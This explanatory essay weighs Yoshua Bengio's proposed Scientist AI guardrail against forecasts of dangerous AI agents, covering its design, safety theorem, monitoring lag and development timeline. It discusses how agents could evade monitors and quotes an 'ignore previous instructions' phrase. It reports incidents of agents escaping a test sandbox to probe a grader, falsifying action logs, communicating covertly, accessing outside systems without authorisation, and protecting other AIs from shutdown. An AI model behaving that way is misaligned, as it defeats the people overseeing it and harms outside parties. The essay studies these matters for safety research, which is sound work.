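# Scientist AI development time compared with short-timeline forecasts of dangerous AI agents

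## What a scientist AI is and why its arrival date matters

Scientist AI is a proposed kind of artificial intelligence that would estimate how likely statements about the world are to be true and would have no goals of its own. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award in 2018, conceived it and is scientific director of LawZero, the non-profit trying to build it. The large AI companies are meanwhile building agents, which plan and act over many steps to reach a goal. Bengio thinks that very capable agents built by today's methods could escape human control, and he proposes Scientist AI as a safer alternative. Its arrival date matters because such agents could be built first.

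Yoshua Bengio recorded an interview with the non-profit 80,000 Hours on April 16, 2026, released on May 7 as *'Godfather of AI' Yoshua Bengio* (2026). In his introduction, the host, Rob Wiblin, says some critics, whom he doesn't name, object that the strongest AI systems are improving quickly and a rival would be very expensive, so by the time Scientist AI is ready it may be "too late to matter". The cost could also cause delay, since an organisation that can't pay for computing power has to wait until somebody else provides it.

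Bengio raised the same worry in the 80,000 Hours interview ("what if it doesn't come fast enough?"). He answered that even a 1% chance of everyone dying is unacceptable, that he sees no better path, and that it would be irrational not to try. This is a good argument for trying even if the odds of success are quite poor, so it doesn't help estimate them. Elsewhere in the interview he says the work won't take a decade, because the design is close to that of current systems, but less than a decade could still be too late.

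The date also matters because an honest checker would be most useful before companies hand the design of the next generation of AI systems over to AI. Bengio's most urgent request to the companies is that they not use systems they can't trust for this work, because a deceptive system could plant backdoors in code too complicated for people to read. A checker that came a year after the handover would have to deal with anything already planted in the code.

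### Agents, predictors and the posterior

Agency comes in degrees. Researchers at LawZero divide it into affordances (the actions open to a system), goal-directedness and intelligence in an abstract on the group's *Research* page. They want to limit affordances and goal-directedness while maximizing intelligence, which leaves a non-agentic predictor. Bengio compares this predictor to a good climate model, which gives the same forecast whether or not the forecast leads people to act foolishly.

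Today's chatbots don't work like this, and Bengio blames both stages of their training. In the first stage, pretraining, a large language model learns to predict the next word of human text. Humans want to survive and to protect their friends, so a model that imitates them well may pick up those drives. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, developers reward the model for finishing tasks or giving responses that people like, which can lead it to acquire goals that nobody chose. Wiblin was surprised that Bengio listed pretraining first, since companies put so much effort into making agents on purpose. Bengio replied that models have disobeyed instructions in order to protect other AI systems from shutdown, and that imitation explains this more easily than reward does. If he's right, developers have to change the training text as well as leave out reinforcement learning.

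A world model is a system's internal account of how things in the world depend on each other. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, July 2026), which sets out the current design, treats a world model as a causal model. This is a program that has an equation for each fact, which determines the fact from its causes and some random noise. Many such programs could fit what we have observed, so the predictor should spread its probability over them.

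How it should do so is the business of the Bayesian posterior, the set of probabilities a reasoner ought to hold after updating its starting beliefs on all the data it has. For a hypothesis h and data D, Bayes' rule gives

P(h | D) = P(D | h) × P(h) / P(D).

The prior P(h) is the starting belief in hypothesis h, and P(D | h) is how probable the data D would be if h were true. Bengio and colleagues write the posterior after n records as Pₙ(·) = P₀(· | Dₙ), and they want a broad prior P₀, for example one that favours short explanations. Computing Pₙ exactly is infeasible for any interesting set of hypotheses, so they want a neural network that approximates it. They call such a network honest if its answers depend only on the prior, the data and the form of the model, and not on the effects the answers will have, so an honest network can still be wrong.

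### From source text to released answer

The process begins with rewriting the training data, which Bengio and colleagues call contextualization. The system deals only in statements that are true or false, such as "Yoshua prefers the color red over others" but not "Red is the best color." Almost everything people have written goes in as a communication act, which records that someone claimed X in a particular venue on a particular date. A separate factual syntax, meaning "X is true", covers direct measurements, the outputs of executed programs, and proven statements. It also expresses hypotheses whose truth nobody knows. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that no human has to sort individual sentences, because engineers can label a whole database at a time.

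A neural network called the predictor then learns from this dataset. It takes a statement y and a context x and returns Q(y | x), its estimate of the posterior probability that y is true given x. The designers require a training objective that reaches zero only when all of the network's answers equal the posterior.

A single pass through the network may answer a hard question poorly, so a second component, the explainer, proposes hidden causes. Given a query, it generates a handful of unobserved statements that might bear on the answer. The predictor assigns them probabilities, and the system averages over several such sets. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a mathematical conjecture, where a proof sketch that holds up justifies more confidence than a raw guess from the axioms. Whenever the record is "someone claimed X", the explainer must include "X is true" among the possible causes.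 The network therefore has to assign a probability to the claim itself, even in subjects where the data contain no verified facts.

The last component is the guardrail, which determines whether an answer is released. Before releasing an answer, the surrounding software queries the predictor for the probability of a specified harm if the answer is released and the probability if no answer is given. It compares the two in log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), and withholds the answer if release would increase the log-odds by at least a set threshold. Suppose, for illustration, that the harm has a probability of 0.1% if no answer is given and 1% if the answer is released. The log-odds rise by about 2.3, so a threshold of 1 would block the answer. The same check can screen the proposed actions of someone else's untrusted agent, provided there is a safe default to fall back on. LawZero intends this to be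 the guardrail's first use. The choice of threshold depends on how much risk is acceptable, which Bengio leaves to society to decide.

### A thousand posts about a flat Earth

Bengio uses the flat Earth as an example, which some invented numbers can illustrate. Suppose a dataset contains a thousand posts claiming that the Earth is flat and three independent measurements, each a thousand times more probable if the Earth is round. Suppose also that flat and round start out equally probable, which is generous to the flat Earth claim.

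A naive reasoner might treat every post as independent evidence and assume that each is twice as probable if the Earth is flat as if it is round. A thousand posts would then multiply the odds of a flat Earth by 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰¹. The measurements reduce those odds by a factor of only 10⁹, which offsets very little of the increase.

The explainer can now add a hidden cause, a community whose members share this belief for social reasons. Suppose such a community would have a one in ten chance of forming on a round Earth, while on a flat Earth people would be certain to write such posts. Once the community exists, its thousand posts are expected, so together they favour a flat Earth by only a factor of 10, and another million posts from the same people would add nothing. The measurements still favour a round Earth by a factor of 10⁹, so the final odds on a flat Earth are about one in a hundred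 million. The posts remain in the data as true records that people wrote them.

This doesn't prove an advantage over existing chatbots, which mostly reject conspiracy theories too. When Wiblin pointed this out, Bengio agreed, at least for models that aren't playing the part of a believer, and moved to errors that most people share, such as prejudices, which current models do reproduce. The harder cases also lack anything like the three measurements. For politics or psychology, the dataset will contain almost only claims, so the network has to carry over the meaning of "X is true" from theorems and program outputs to questions about people's intentions. If this fails, Bengio expects the system to give probabilities far from 0 and 1, which would at least be cautious. In the paper, Bengio and colleagues list the carry-over among their assumptions and propose tests for it, such as asking about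 a claim in both syntaxes and checking whether the answers differ as they should. Whether it works seems to be an open empirical question.

### Training that ignores consequences

Suppose the system tells a forum of Flat Earth believers that it assigns a tiny probability to the Earth being flat, and they rate the answer badly. In ordinary training from human feedback, those ratings would push the model towards an answer they liked better. Scientist AI is not trained to please its raters. Bengio and colleagues require that nothing in the objective, the update rule or the choice among saved versions of the network reward or penalise a predictor for what its answers cause, a property they call consequence-invariance. The complaints may still enter a later, larger dataset as communication acts ("this user wrote that the answer was wrong"), which the model would then be trained to explain like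 any other claim.

The rule also covers a subtler danger. Earlier writers on "oracle" AI, systems that only answer questions, assumed these systems would be trained by rewarding good predictions. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Bengio objects that a system rewarded for all its future predictions could gain by lying now, for instance to obtain more computing power or to make the world simpler to predict, which killing everyone would do. Scientist AI is trained only to fit the fixed record of the past.

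Some forecasts can make themselves true. If voters trust the system, predicting that either candidate will win an election might get that candidate elected, so accuracy alone can't determine which forecast to release. The designers therefore have the predictor answer conditional questions of the form "if we release this forecast, what follows?" The surrounding software must then choose between the two self-fulfilling forecasts using explicit criteria that people can audit, such as which has the lower probability of harm.

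The authors also give a formal version. They imagine reshuffling the futures of all possible worlds while keeping every past and every prior probability the same. Training is consequence-invariant if it treats a reshuffled predictor exactly as it treated the original. In their example, a point moves left or right along a line, and the released forecast influences each step. To steer the point towards +5, a predictor would have to push it right from below +5 and left from above. Invariance under a mirror flip forbids this, because any pull towards +5 on one side must come with an equal pull towards −5 on the other. The authors admit that a pull towards zero still passes the test, since zero is its own mirror image. They also admit that the formal condition is hard to check by watching a system's behaviour, but they think it should be possible to write an objective that satisfies it by construction.

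### What the safety theorem claims

Even with an honest objective, training starts from a random network and never quite reaches the posterior. Could it produce a dangerous predictor along the way by accident? The theorem in Bengio and colleagues addresses this. Fix some harmful event, such as the system escaping human oversight. A predictor counts as dangerous if using it, with its guardrail on, raises the log-odds of that event by more than a set amount over a system that never answers anything. Then at every step of training

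probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

All the networks that random initialisation could produce can be sorted into narrow bands, so that the networks in each band miss the posterior by about the same amount. R is the largest share of dangerous networks in any band. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply the dangerous share within a band. If R were one in a billion and C were a thousand, the bound would be one in a million.

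The proof takes a few lines, and the authors acknowledge that it is just algebra once C is assumed to be finite. The result depends on C and R being small. For R, they argue that serious harm takes many coordinated mistakes. For example, a predictor guarding a mental-health chatbot might have to approve 100 harmful turns with each of 100 users. If one network in a hundred made any given mistake, and mistakes were independent, the share that made all ten thousand would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. For C, they argue that nothing in training without any signal about consequences would favor such a rare set of networks.

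How far to trust this depends mostly on whether the mistakes are independent, which the paper assumes only to give a sense of scale. Neural networks tend to make mistakes in clusters. One badly learned concept of harm could spoil thousands of judgments at once, so ten thousand mistakes might amount to only a few independent ones. An appendix to the paper describes a similar possibility, in which dangerous predictors are less rare where harmful errors lie along directions that hardly change the training objective. Nobody can compute C or R directly. Finding many dangerous predictors in one band would refute the claim that R is small, but finding none wouldn't establish it. The 99.999% safety level that Bengio mentioned to 80,000 Hours has to be his own judgment, since the theorem gives no number.

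The theorem also doesn't cover misuse, where people deliberately use an honest predictor to cause harm, or honest error, where the system misjudges a danger because it had too little data or computing power. It measures danger by the posterior, so the guarantee doesn't cover hazards that the data never revealed. The authors separately assume that many releases, each acceptable alone, won't add up to an unacceptable total. They also set aside adversarial queries, interactions between several predictors, and agents built on top of the predictor. The last omission matters commercially because customers want agents. Bengio said in April that the same mathematics extends to an agent, but the July paper leaves that case to future work.

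The most important gap for the arrival date is in the first step, contextualization. Bengio and colleagues specify it only as a list of requirements and say they provide no completed algorithm. Someone still has to write software that turns the raw text of the internet into true-or-false statements, attaches the right source to each, and falls back on "someone claimed" when in doubt. This may not be very hard. Wiblin suggested that a rough first version could use existing language models for much of the labelling, and Bengio answered that this was exactly the plan. The paper also reports no experiment showing that a predictor trained this way matches a normal language model, and its accuracy claims hold in the limit of unlimited data and computation. As of July 2026, scientist AI is a theory with fairly detailed requirements, and Bengio and his critics disagree about how long it takes to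 turn such a theory into a working system.

### Development time, danger date and gap

Three quantities make the disagreement something one can calculate. Development time is the calendar time from now until a stated version of Scientist AI works and can be used. The version has to be stated, because a rough guardrail and a full agent could be years apart. The danger date is the date at which forecasters expect AI agents to reach a stated dangerous capability. The gap is the difference:

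gap = (today + development time) − danger date.

A positive gap means that Scientist AI comes too late. If development takes four years from October 2026 and the danger date is April 2029, Scientist AI is ready in October 2030 and the gap is plus 18 months. If development takes two years instead, the gap is minus six months and the critics are narrowly wrong. Six months may still be too short for a company to test and install a new guardrail. Wiblin doubted that the leading companies, at their present pace, would have the capacity to pay attention to good results, and Bengio said he shared the concern.

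## Choosing the two end points: a usable scientist AI and a dangerous agent

Whether Scientist AI comes too late depends first on which version of it is compared with which danger. Suppose, with invented dates, that LawZero has a rough guardrail working in October 2027 and that somebody finishes a full Scientist AI agent in October 2032. Suppose also that agents became dangerous hackers in October 2026 and will become superintelligent in October 2031. A critic who compares the full agent with the hackers will conclude that Scientist AI comes six years late, while a supporter who compares the guardrail with superintelligence will conclude that it comes four years early. They agree on every date, so better forecasts wouldn't settle their argument.

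### Four versions of Scientist AI

In his April interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio used the name "Scientist AI" for several different systems. They differ in purpose, in how much computing power they need, and in how much of the safety theorem still applies, so it helps to label them with letters.

Version A is a guardrail built from an existing open-weight model, meaning one whose developer has published its parameters for anyone to run and modify. Engineers would fine-tune the model, or train it further, on contextualized data with the Scientist AI objective. Fine-tuning costs far less than training a model from scratch, so a small non-profit can afford it. Bengio would rather start from a model that hasn't yet gone through reinforcement learning. He hopes to show that deception falls as fine-tuning continues, while capability stays level.

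Capability is hard to measure here. Bengio's team found that most open-weight models do worse on benchmarks after a little fine-tuning on any data, probably because their developers had trained them too closely to the tests. A lower score after the conversion could mean that the new objective made the model less capable, or that the old score was inflated. Bengio said the team still had to find a way around this. One control would be a copy of the same model given the same amount of ordinary fine-tuning.

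Version A loses the mathematical guarantee because it fine-tunes a pretrained network. The bound in Bengio and colleagues depends on how rare dangerous networks are among those with random initial parameters. They are plausibly rare, because a random network can't do anything difficult, harmful or otherwise. A pretrained network has already learned from an enormous amount of human text and, if Bengio is right about pretraining, has picked up some human drives. The theorem gives no reason to think that dangerous networks are rare near that starting point.

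A weaker result in an appendix to the paper may still help. If the predictor gets closer and closer to the posterior as computation grows, and a guardrail using the exact posterior would be safe enough, then the real system becomes safe enough in the limit. This argument doesn't depend on the starting point, so it gives some reason to expect more fine-tuning to help. But nobody knows how close to the limit a feasible amount of fine-tuning would get. Bengio thinks version A is "probably going to be fine anyway", depending on how much fine-tuning people are willing to do.

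For version B, a demonstration, LawZero would train a model with fewer than 10 billion parameters from scratch, which academic groups have done at that size. It would then compare B with an ordinary open-weight model of the same size trained on the same data. If B were more honest and no less capable, that would show that the objective works on a small scale. The theorem could apply to B because no conventional pretraining comes first, although Bengio expects the early systems to violate some of its conditions. Whether the theorem applies hardly matters for B, because a model this small is very unlikely to escape control.

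B is useful mainly for persuading funders. Wiblin brought up GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 language model, which was "complete rubbish" but drew many people into the field. B protects nobody by itself, so it makes no sense as the end point when calculating the gap. But it may well have to exist before anyone pays for version C.

Version C is a predictor trained from scratch at frontier scale, with about as much computing power as the strongest current models. As a guardrail, it should be able to follow what the strongest agents are doing, and on its own it could make forecasts and suggest hypotheses to scientists. If its training meets all the conditions, the theorem applies to it in full. In his summary of the interview, Wiblin puts the cost in the billions and says companies, governments or philanthropists would have to pay it. LawZero's new backing from the Canadian and German governments is 300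 million Canadian dollars, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (2026). Frontier scale keeps growing, so each year of delay makes C more expensive.

Bengio doesn't expect C to cost a company much more than the ordinary model it would have trained anyway. He expects C to be more capable, because its explanations have to break down into steps, as a proof does. Wiblin doubted this, since companies would surely be investing in the idea if it were true. Bengio answered that he hadn't yet published the mathematics, and that competition kept companies focused on small changes to their current methods. The paper has been public since July, so lack of access to the mathematics explains less of their indifference as time passes.

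Version D is an agent built on the predictor. In the simplest form, software uses the predictor to estimate how likely each possible action is to achieve the user's goal and how likely it is to cause harm, then picks an action. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, describe a similar design in which ordinary software stores the goal, makes the plan and proposes each step. Their example is an agent proposing to install a software patch. The predictor estimates how likely the patch is to repair the flaw, interrupt an essential service or open another security hole, and the agent may install it only if the estimates meet limits people set in advance. LawZero's press release for the July paper, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), also describes leaving actions to separate code that people can audit.

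In April, Bengio described a more ambitious design, a single network that learns both to choose actions and to predict harm. He was concerned that if separate teams train the part that chooses actions and the guardrail, the first part may find actions that the guardrail wrongly accepts. A team that trains both can keep the part that chooses actions away from areas where the harm estimates are unreliable.

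This version needs a network of roughly state-of-the-art size, and Bengio said his "little nonprofit" couldn't train one. It also has the least published support of the versions trained from scratch, because the July theorem doesn't cover agents. Auditable code would help, since people could read which goal the software is pursuing, but it wouldn't replace the missing proof.

### The "anytime answer"

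Bengio replied to the "too late" objection that LawZero's plan should give an "anytime answer". Computer scientists call a procedure "anytime" if it can be stopped at any moment and still give the best result so far. LawZero would have a rough guardrail early, probably without the guarantee, and stronger versions if it has more time. Companies could add the early guardrail to the monitors they already run. Bengio said that this would reduce the risk "to some extent" and so leave more time to develop the agent.

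This is a good reply to critics who look only at C or D, because they now have to show that the early versions also come too late. As a guardrail, A does not slow the development of more capable agents, but it can lower the chance of disaster until something better is available.

Suppose, for illustration, that agents carry a 5% risk of catastrophe each year and that the wait lasts four years. The total risk is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 18.5%. A guardrail that halves the yearly risk brings the total down to about 9.6% if it is there from the start, or about 11.9% if it arrives a year late. A guardrail that arrives on time but cuts the yearly risk by only a tenth leaves the total at about 16.8%. With numbers like these, how well version A works matters more than whether it comes this year or next.

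A guardrail could also increase the use of agents. Bengio expects the first customers to be in fields such as banking and the military, where organisations need reliability most. Some of these organisations now avoid using agents because they don't trust them. If version A makes them confident enough to start, it has to remove more risk than the extra use adds in order to reduce risk overall.

Bengio doesn't seem to be counting on early versions alone. CBS News reports in *We're racing towards huge dangers* that he wants companies, governments and laboratory employees to stop developing ever more capable AI systems. He has other reasons for this, including his fear that a few people will use AI to seize power, which his guardrails wouldn't prevent. But a slowdown would also push back the danger date, which version A can't do.

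### How much risk the early guardrail would remove

Wiblin argued that simple fixes that cut the chance of disaster from 50% to 10% would gain 40 percentage points, while perfect safety after that could gain only another 10. He was explaining why most safety researchers work on patching current systems, but the same arithmetic supports putting version A ahead of version C. Bengio replied that the step from 10% to zero is infinitely better on a logarithmic scale, and that people should attempt both. Wiblin's linear scale seems the right one for deciding what to do first.

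Companies already run monitors, so version A adds protection only by catching harmful actions that those monitors miss. Suppose a company's current monitor misses 10% of harmful actions and the new guardrail misses 20%. If their mistakes are independent, only 2% of harmful actions get past both. If the guardrail misses every action that the current monitor misses, it adds nothing, because 10% still get through.

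Wiblin had noticed that Anthropic used its Mythos model to monitor Mythos because weaker models did the job less well. He thought that even a much less intelligent guardrail might be worth having if it had been built in a very different way, since it would be less likely to cover for the agent. Bengio agreed completely. But the argument applies better to a predictor trained from scratch than to version A, the fine-tuned guardrail, which starts as an ordinary language model trained on much the same text as the agent it monitors. Version A could share the agent's blind spots, and even the tendency to protect other AI systems that Bengio attributes to pretraining, unless the fine-tuning removes that tendency.

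*SafePyramid* (2026) tested how well 10 frontier language models and 5 specialised guard models could apply a written safety policy to invented conversations about matters such as fraud, defamation and privacy. The tests covered single rules, rules that depend on one another, and policies that define their own concepts. The paper found the models "far from reliable", especially on dependent rules and new concepts. This is a problem for version A, which would start from models like these and would also have to apply a description of harm that people wrote in ordinary language.

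I wouldn't put much weight on the result, because none of these models had the Scientist AI training, and judging a conversation is different from judging an agent's actions.

The researchers also found that models improved when they checked the rules one at a time. That is encouraging for LawZero, whose guardrail checks the probability of one specified harm at a time.

### Whether the guardrail has to keep up with the agent

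The end point for a guardrail may also keep moving. In 2025 Bengio told The Guardian, as TRT World reported, that it was "really important that the guardrail AI be at least as smart as" the agent it monitors. He gave this as a reason LawZero would eventually need donors, governments or companies to fund training on the scale of the leading models. In April 2026 he told 80,000 Hours that a guardrail doesn't need as much computing power as the agent, because it specialises in predicting harm. If the earlier statement is right, version A is never finished, because the agents it has to match improve every few months.

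The two statements are compatible if a specialised model can be as good as the agent at the one task that matters while being worse at everything else. Bengio still has the worry behind the first statement. In the same April interview, he agreed that an agent could outwit a much less intelligent guardrail, and he complained that companies now have two bad choices of monitor. A small classifier may not be intelligent enough to catch a clever agent. A full-size language model may be, but it roughly doubles the computing cost, and nobody can be sure that it's honest. He compared it to a prison guard whom the prisoners might corrupt.

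Whether predicting harm is a narrow skill depends on the harm. If an agent logs into another company's server with a stolen password, a fairly modest model can detect the problem, even if it could never have planned the break-in. If an agent rewrites the training code for the next AI system and hides a flaw in it, the guardrail has to understand the code about as well as the agent does. So a guardrail can be much less capable than the agent for some harms but must nearly match it for others.

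One can put this in months. Let the lag be the time by which the guardrail's underlying model trails the best agents, and let the tolerable lag be the most it can trail and still catch the harm in question. The guardrail is good enough as long as

lag ≤ tolerable lag.

Bengio's 2025 statement sets the tolerable lag at zero, and his 2026 statement allows it to be larger.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best models overall. Version A would inherit that delay from its starting model and add the time needed for conversion. If the first conversion took six months, the guardrail would be ten months behind when it was ready. If later conversions took one month each, the lag would fall to five months. A company that converted its own newest model would avoid the four-month delay, which is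 a strong reason for LawZero to want companies to do the work. Laboratories also use new models internally before releasing them, so a guardrail made from public models could be even further behind the agents inside a laboratory.

A four-month lag is optimistic for version C. The companies behind the leading open-weight models use methods already known to work, and many have far more money than LawZero. A predictor with a new objective and a new way of preparing data would probably trail by more than four months, at least on the first attempt.

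A guardrail that falls behind the agent can fail by being unsure too often, even if it doesn't miss dangerous actions. Bengio wants the predictor to estimate how much it can trust each answer, so that the system can refuse an action when it isn't sure. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions a day and the guardrail is unsure about 1% of them, leaving 100 for people to review. If the agent improves and the guardrail doesn't, the unsure share might rise to 20%, leaving 2,000. A company under competitive pressure would be tempted to raise the threshold for refusal and let more actions through. The guardrail would then fail because reviewing the uncertain cases cost too much, even though its estimates were still accurate.

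This only works if the guardrail can detect its own uncertainty. An agent trying to get past it will look for actions that it wrongly and confidently approves. Bengio called the completely adversarial case "hopeless", because no guardrail is perfect and a determined opponent will eventually find the flaws. The danger is greatest if the agent learns from the guardrail's past decisions, so companies could help by keeping those decisions out of the agent's training. Bengio and colleagues also expect contextualization to give partial protection. If an agent writes "ignore previous instructions" in a message, contextualization records only that somebody wrote those words, so the predictor has no reason to obey them.

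### When an agent counts as dangerous

The date when agents become dangerous needs to be defined as carefully as the version of Scientist AI. People who worry about agents usually have one of four things in mind: severe cyber capability, the automation of AI research, the ability to evade human oversight, or superintelligence. Agents have already reached at least one of these.

In September 2026 OpenAI designated GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the Critical level of cyber capability, the highest level in the company's safety framework. The designation describes what the model can do, and a company could in principle keep such a model well guarded, but incidents earlier in the year make that less reassuring. Lu and Bengio recount that in July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Roughly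 700 of about 1,200 agents took part. Anthropic later disclosed that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations during tests that were supposed to have no internet connection.

These agents were doing hacking exercises, so the incidents don't show that agents in ordinary jobs will go looking for companies to attack. Lu and Bengio also describe a more everyday case, in which a man in Australia asked his personal agent whether it could move him up the waiting list for a gym class, and it cancelled a stranger's place. The harm was trivial, but nobody had told the agent to remove anyone, and it couldn't restore the booking.

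Agents have partly reached the threshold of evading oversight. Bengio, in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (2026), stresses that agents in the recent incidents tried to avoid detection. At OpenAI, about 7% of the agents that investigators examined had tested, on a small scale, a way to falsify the record of their own actions. Staff noticed some unauthorised communication between agents in late May but didn't see what it meant, and the wider investigation began only on July 19, nearly two months later. These agents are still far from being able to hide indefinitely from people who are looking for them.

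The same incidents give a rough idea of what version A might have caught. Some agents wrote in their reasoning that their actions were outside the scope of the task, then found excuses for continuing. A checker wouldn't need to be very capable to flag that, or a break-in at an outside company. The messages agents left for one another would have been harder to flag, since each could look harmless alone. In Anthropic's case, the instructions described the targets as simulated, and a naive guardrail might have treated this as fact. A predictor trained on contextualized data should treat it as someone's claim and still estimate how likely the targets are to be real.

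OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the test's automatic grader worked, because they wrongly believed it would inspect their records and reject answers they had got by a shortcut. They also shared what they learned. This is very close to the adversarial case that Bengio calls hopeless, in which a group of agents studies the system that checks them. Several of the other failures, such as weak passwords and a misconfigured network, didn't involve judging harm at all. Lu and Bengio therefore want the predictor to be one layer among several, alongside ordinary access controls, independent checks and silent monitoring that the agent can't reach. Version A looks useful as one of those layers but quite inadequate as the only protection.

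The automation of AI research is harder to date because it happens by degrees. AI systems already do part of the work, while people still direct it. For Scientist AI, the important moment is when people hand AI design over to systems that nobody can check. In April, Wiblin thought the companies were on track to start fully automated research with the AI monitoring itself, and to feel reassured when it flagged nothing. Forecasters usually date more precise milestones, such as when AI can take over a company's coding.

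Superintelligence, AI far better than people at almost every intellectual task, doesn't exist yet. Bengio's 99.999% safety level is meant for the danger it would pose, and a guardrail without a guarantee can't provide that level of safety.

If agents have already crossed the danger threshold, the gap grows by a month every month that the scientist AI remains unfinished. For example, if the danger date is September 2026, anything unfinished in October 2026 is late. The critics are then right by definition, but they would be equally right about every other safety measure that isn't ready yet. The gap is then best read as how long people are exposed to the danger without this particular protection. If the threshold still lies ahead, the gap can be positive or negative, so the forecasts matter.

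### Which version to compare with which danger

A sensible rule is to compare each danger with the earliest version that would substantially reduce it. This rules out the critic's comparison of the full agent with today's hackers, because a much simpler guardrail could already help against them. It also rules out the supporter's comparison of that guardrail with superintelligence. The rule excludes version B entirely, because B is a step towards C and protects nobody.

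| Danger | Status in October 2026 | Version to compare | Reason for the pairing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe cyber capability | Reached | A, the fine-tuned guardrail | A model that trails the agent can still recognise many break-ins |
| Ability to evade human oversight | Partly reached: agents avoided full discovery for weeks | A while its lag is tolerable, then C | Agents may study the guardrail, so a weak one will stop working |
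| Automation of AI research | Partly reached: people still direct the work | C, the frontier-scale predictor, used as a guardrail | Finding a hidden flaw in code can take as much ability as planting it |
| Superintelligence | Not reached | D, the agent built on the predictor, with C as the minimum | Customers will want capable agents, and a guardrail without a guarantee is too weak |

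## Estimating development time from LawZero's plans and resources

LawZero gives no completion date for any version of Scientist AI in its paper on the safety theorem or in its September funding announcement. This section therefore estimates development time from the group's record, its money and staff, and the work that remains. The estimates run from October 2026 to the completion of each of the four versions described above: A, a guardrail fine-tuned from an existing model; B, a small demonstration trained from scratch; C, a predictor at frontier scale; and D, an agent built on the predictor.

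### The record so far

Scientist AI grew out of work that predates LawZero. In 2021 Bengio and his colleagues introduced GFlowNets, neural networks that learn to generate things, such as candidate molecules, with a probability proportional to a score. If the score of a hypothesis is its prior times the probability it gives to the data, the network generates hypotheses in proportion to their posterior probability, without listing them all. The explainer in the current design does something similar. In 2024 Bengio and others wrote about cautious Bayesian oracles and how a system that is unsure which hypothesis is true can still put an upper limit on the probability of harm. A paper in February 2025 presented Scientist AI as an alternative to superintelligent agents.

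Bengio launched LawZero in June 2025. The Logic's *Gates Foundation backs Bengio's LawZero for AI safety research* reports that it had US$30 million at launch and more than US$35 million after a grant from the Gates Foundation. In April 2026, Bengio told 80,000 Hours that he had held the main intuitions for almost two years and had spent about eight months turning them into precise mathematics. The formal safety paper came out within three months of that interview, and Digital Journal's *Yoshua Bengio's answer to AI you can't govern is another AI* (2026) covered it on July 3.

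It took about two years to get from the intuitions to the theorem. We can't use that pace to estimate how long a training system will take to build, because building one is different work from proving a theorem. LawZero's engineering record is only sixteen months old, and the one experimental finding Bengio described in April was that other developers' open-weight models lose benchmark scores after slight fine-tuning.

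Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, an excerpt from a book of Canadian ideas for 2027, gives the clearest public target. It reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027 and that Scientist AI will first be used as a guardrail. A product can be demonstrated well before a bank would rely on it, so this is at most a target for an early form of version A.

### "The coming year or two"

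Bengio has been less specific about timing. In the April interview he said that the work wouldn't take a decade, that LawZero needed to speed up its engineering "in the coming year or two", and that he thought the group could do the work "pretty quickly" with the right resources for training.

None of these is a delivery date. Taken literally, "not a decade" rules out only dates after April 2036. "The coming year or two" is the period in which LawZero needs more computing power and engineers, and Bengio didn't promise to finish within it. If it were treated as a deadline, it would fall between April 2027 and April 2028 and could sensibly apply only to A or B, since C and D need money that LawZero doesn't have.

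Bengio also gave a reason to discount his optimism. He said that people in any organisation, "including me", want to feel good about their work, and that this biases them. He was mostly talking about the AI companies, but the bias surely also affects his estimate of how soon Scientist AI will work.

Two of his short-range predictions in that interview did come true. He said he would publish the theory paper, and he did. He was also "pretty confident" that LawZero would have hundreds of millions "pretty soon", and the Canadian and German commitment came five months later. But the paper and the funding were both well under way when he spoke, so these predictions are weak evidence about research whose outcome is still unknown.

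### The two experimental tracks

LawZero plans two experimental tracks, fine-tuning for version A and training from scratch for version B. Both need contextualized data, so the rewriting software comes first.

The small models are cheap enough that computing power shouldn't hold them up for long. A common rule of thumb puts the computation needed for training at

6 × parameters × tokens,

where a token is a word or a piece of one. For 8 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens, that is about 10²³ operations. A chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would need about 67,000 hours, so 500 such chips would finish in under six days. At an assumed US$3 per chip-hour, the run would cost about US$200,000.

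Training Scientist AI would cost more than this because the explainer adds work. Even at ten times the price, a run would take about two months on the same chips and cost US$2 million. LawZero could pay for several such runs from its donations.

Rewriting the data also takes computing power. A language model needs about 2 × parameters × tokens operations to read a text, so an 8-billion-parameter model that read the whole dataset would use a third as much computation as the training run, plus more to write out the statements. A labelling model with 70 billion parameters would use about three times as much as the training run. At frontier scale, labelling would take less computation than training, because the labelling model can stay the same size while the predictor becomes far larger.

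Version B would also measure k, the ratio of the new objective's training cost to that of ordinary training at equal capability. This matters a great deal for version C because a frontier-scale run would cost roughly k times the usual price. Bengio expects k to be near 1, in which case companies would lose little by using the method. If k turns out to be 5, B will have shown that the method works but that almost nobody can afford it.

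The fine-tuning track gives a more capable model sooner. If deception is still falling when the experiment ends, the team will know it needs to fine-tune for longer, but not how much longer.

The other half of the test is whether the model keeps its capabilities, which the inflated benchmark scores make harder to measure. Suppose a model scores 80, a copy with ordinary fine-tuning scores 72, and a copy with the same amount of Scientist AI fine-tuning scores 71. The new objective then accounts for only about one point of the nine-point drop. A critic could still object that the benchmarks are unreliable. New tests that no developer has trained on would be more convincing, and the Gates Foundation gave its grant partly for new benchmarks. An estimate should include the time needed to write them.

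### Staff and computing power

*The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* (Patriquin, 2026) reports that LawZero had roughly 40 staff in July 2026. Sam Ramadori, LawZero's co-president, expected about 100 within a year and well over 300 in the years after that. Going from 40 to 100 means hiring five people a month for a year. Experienced staff will have to interview and train the new hires, so the work will probably speed up some months after the headcount grows.

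More engineers will help most with the rewriting software and the guardrail. They will help less with testing whether the factual syntax carries over from mathematics to politics, since a larger team still has to wait for the experiments.

LawZero's executives also told Patriquin that they haven't decided what comes after the guardrail. Catherine Saine, the vice-president of development and operations, imagines building LawZero's methods into the models of companies such as Cohere, a Canadian AI developer, and says that "maybe at the end" there will be a totally new model. So LawZero has a plan for version A but only hopes to build version C.

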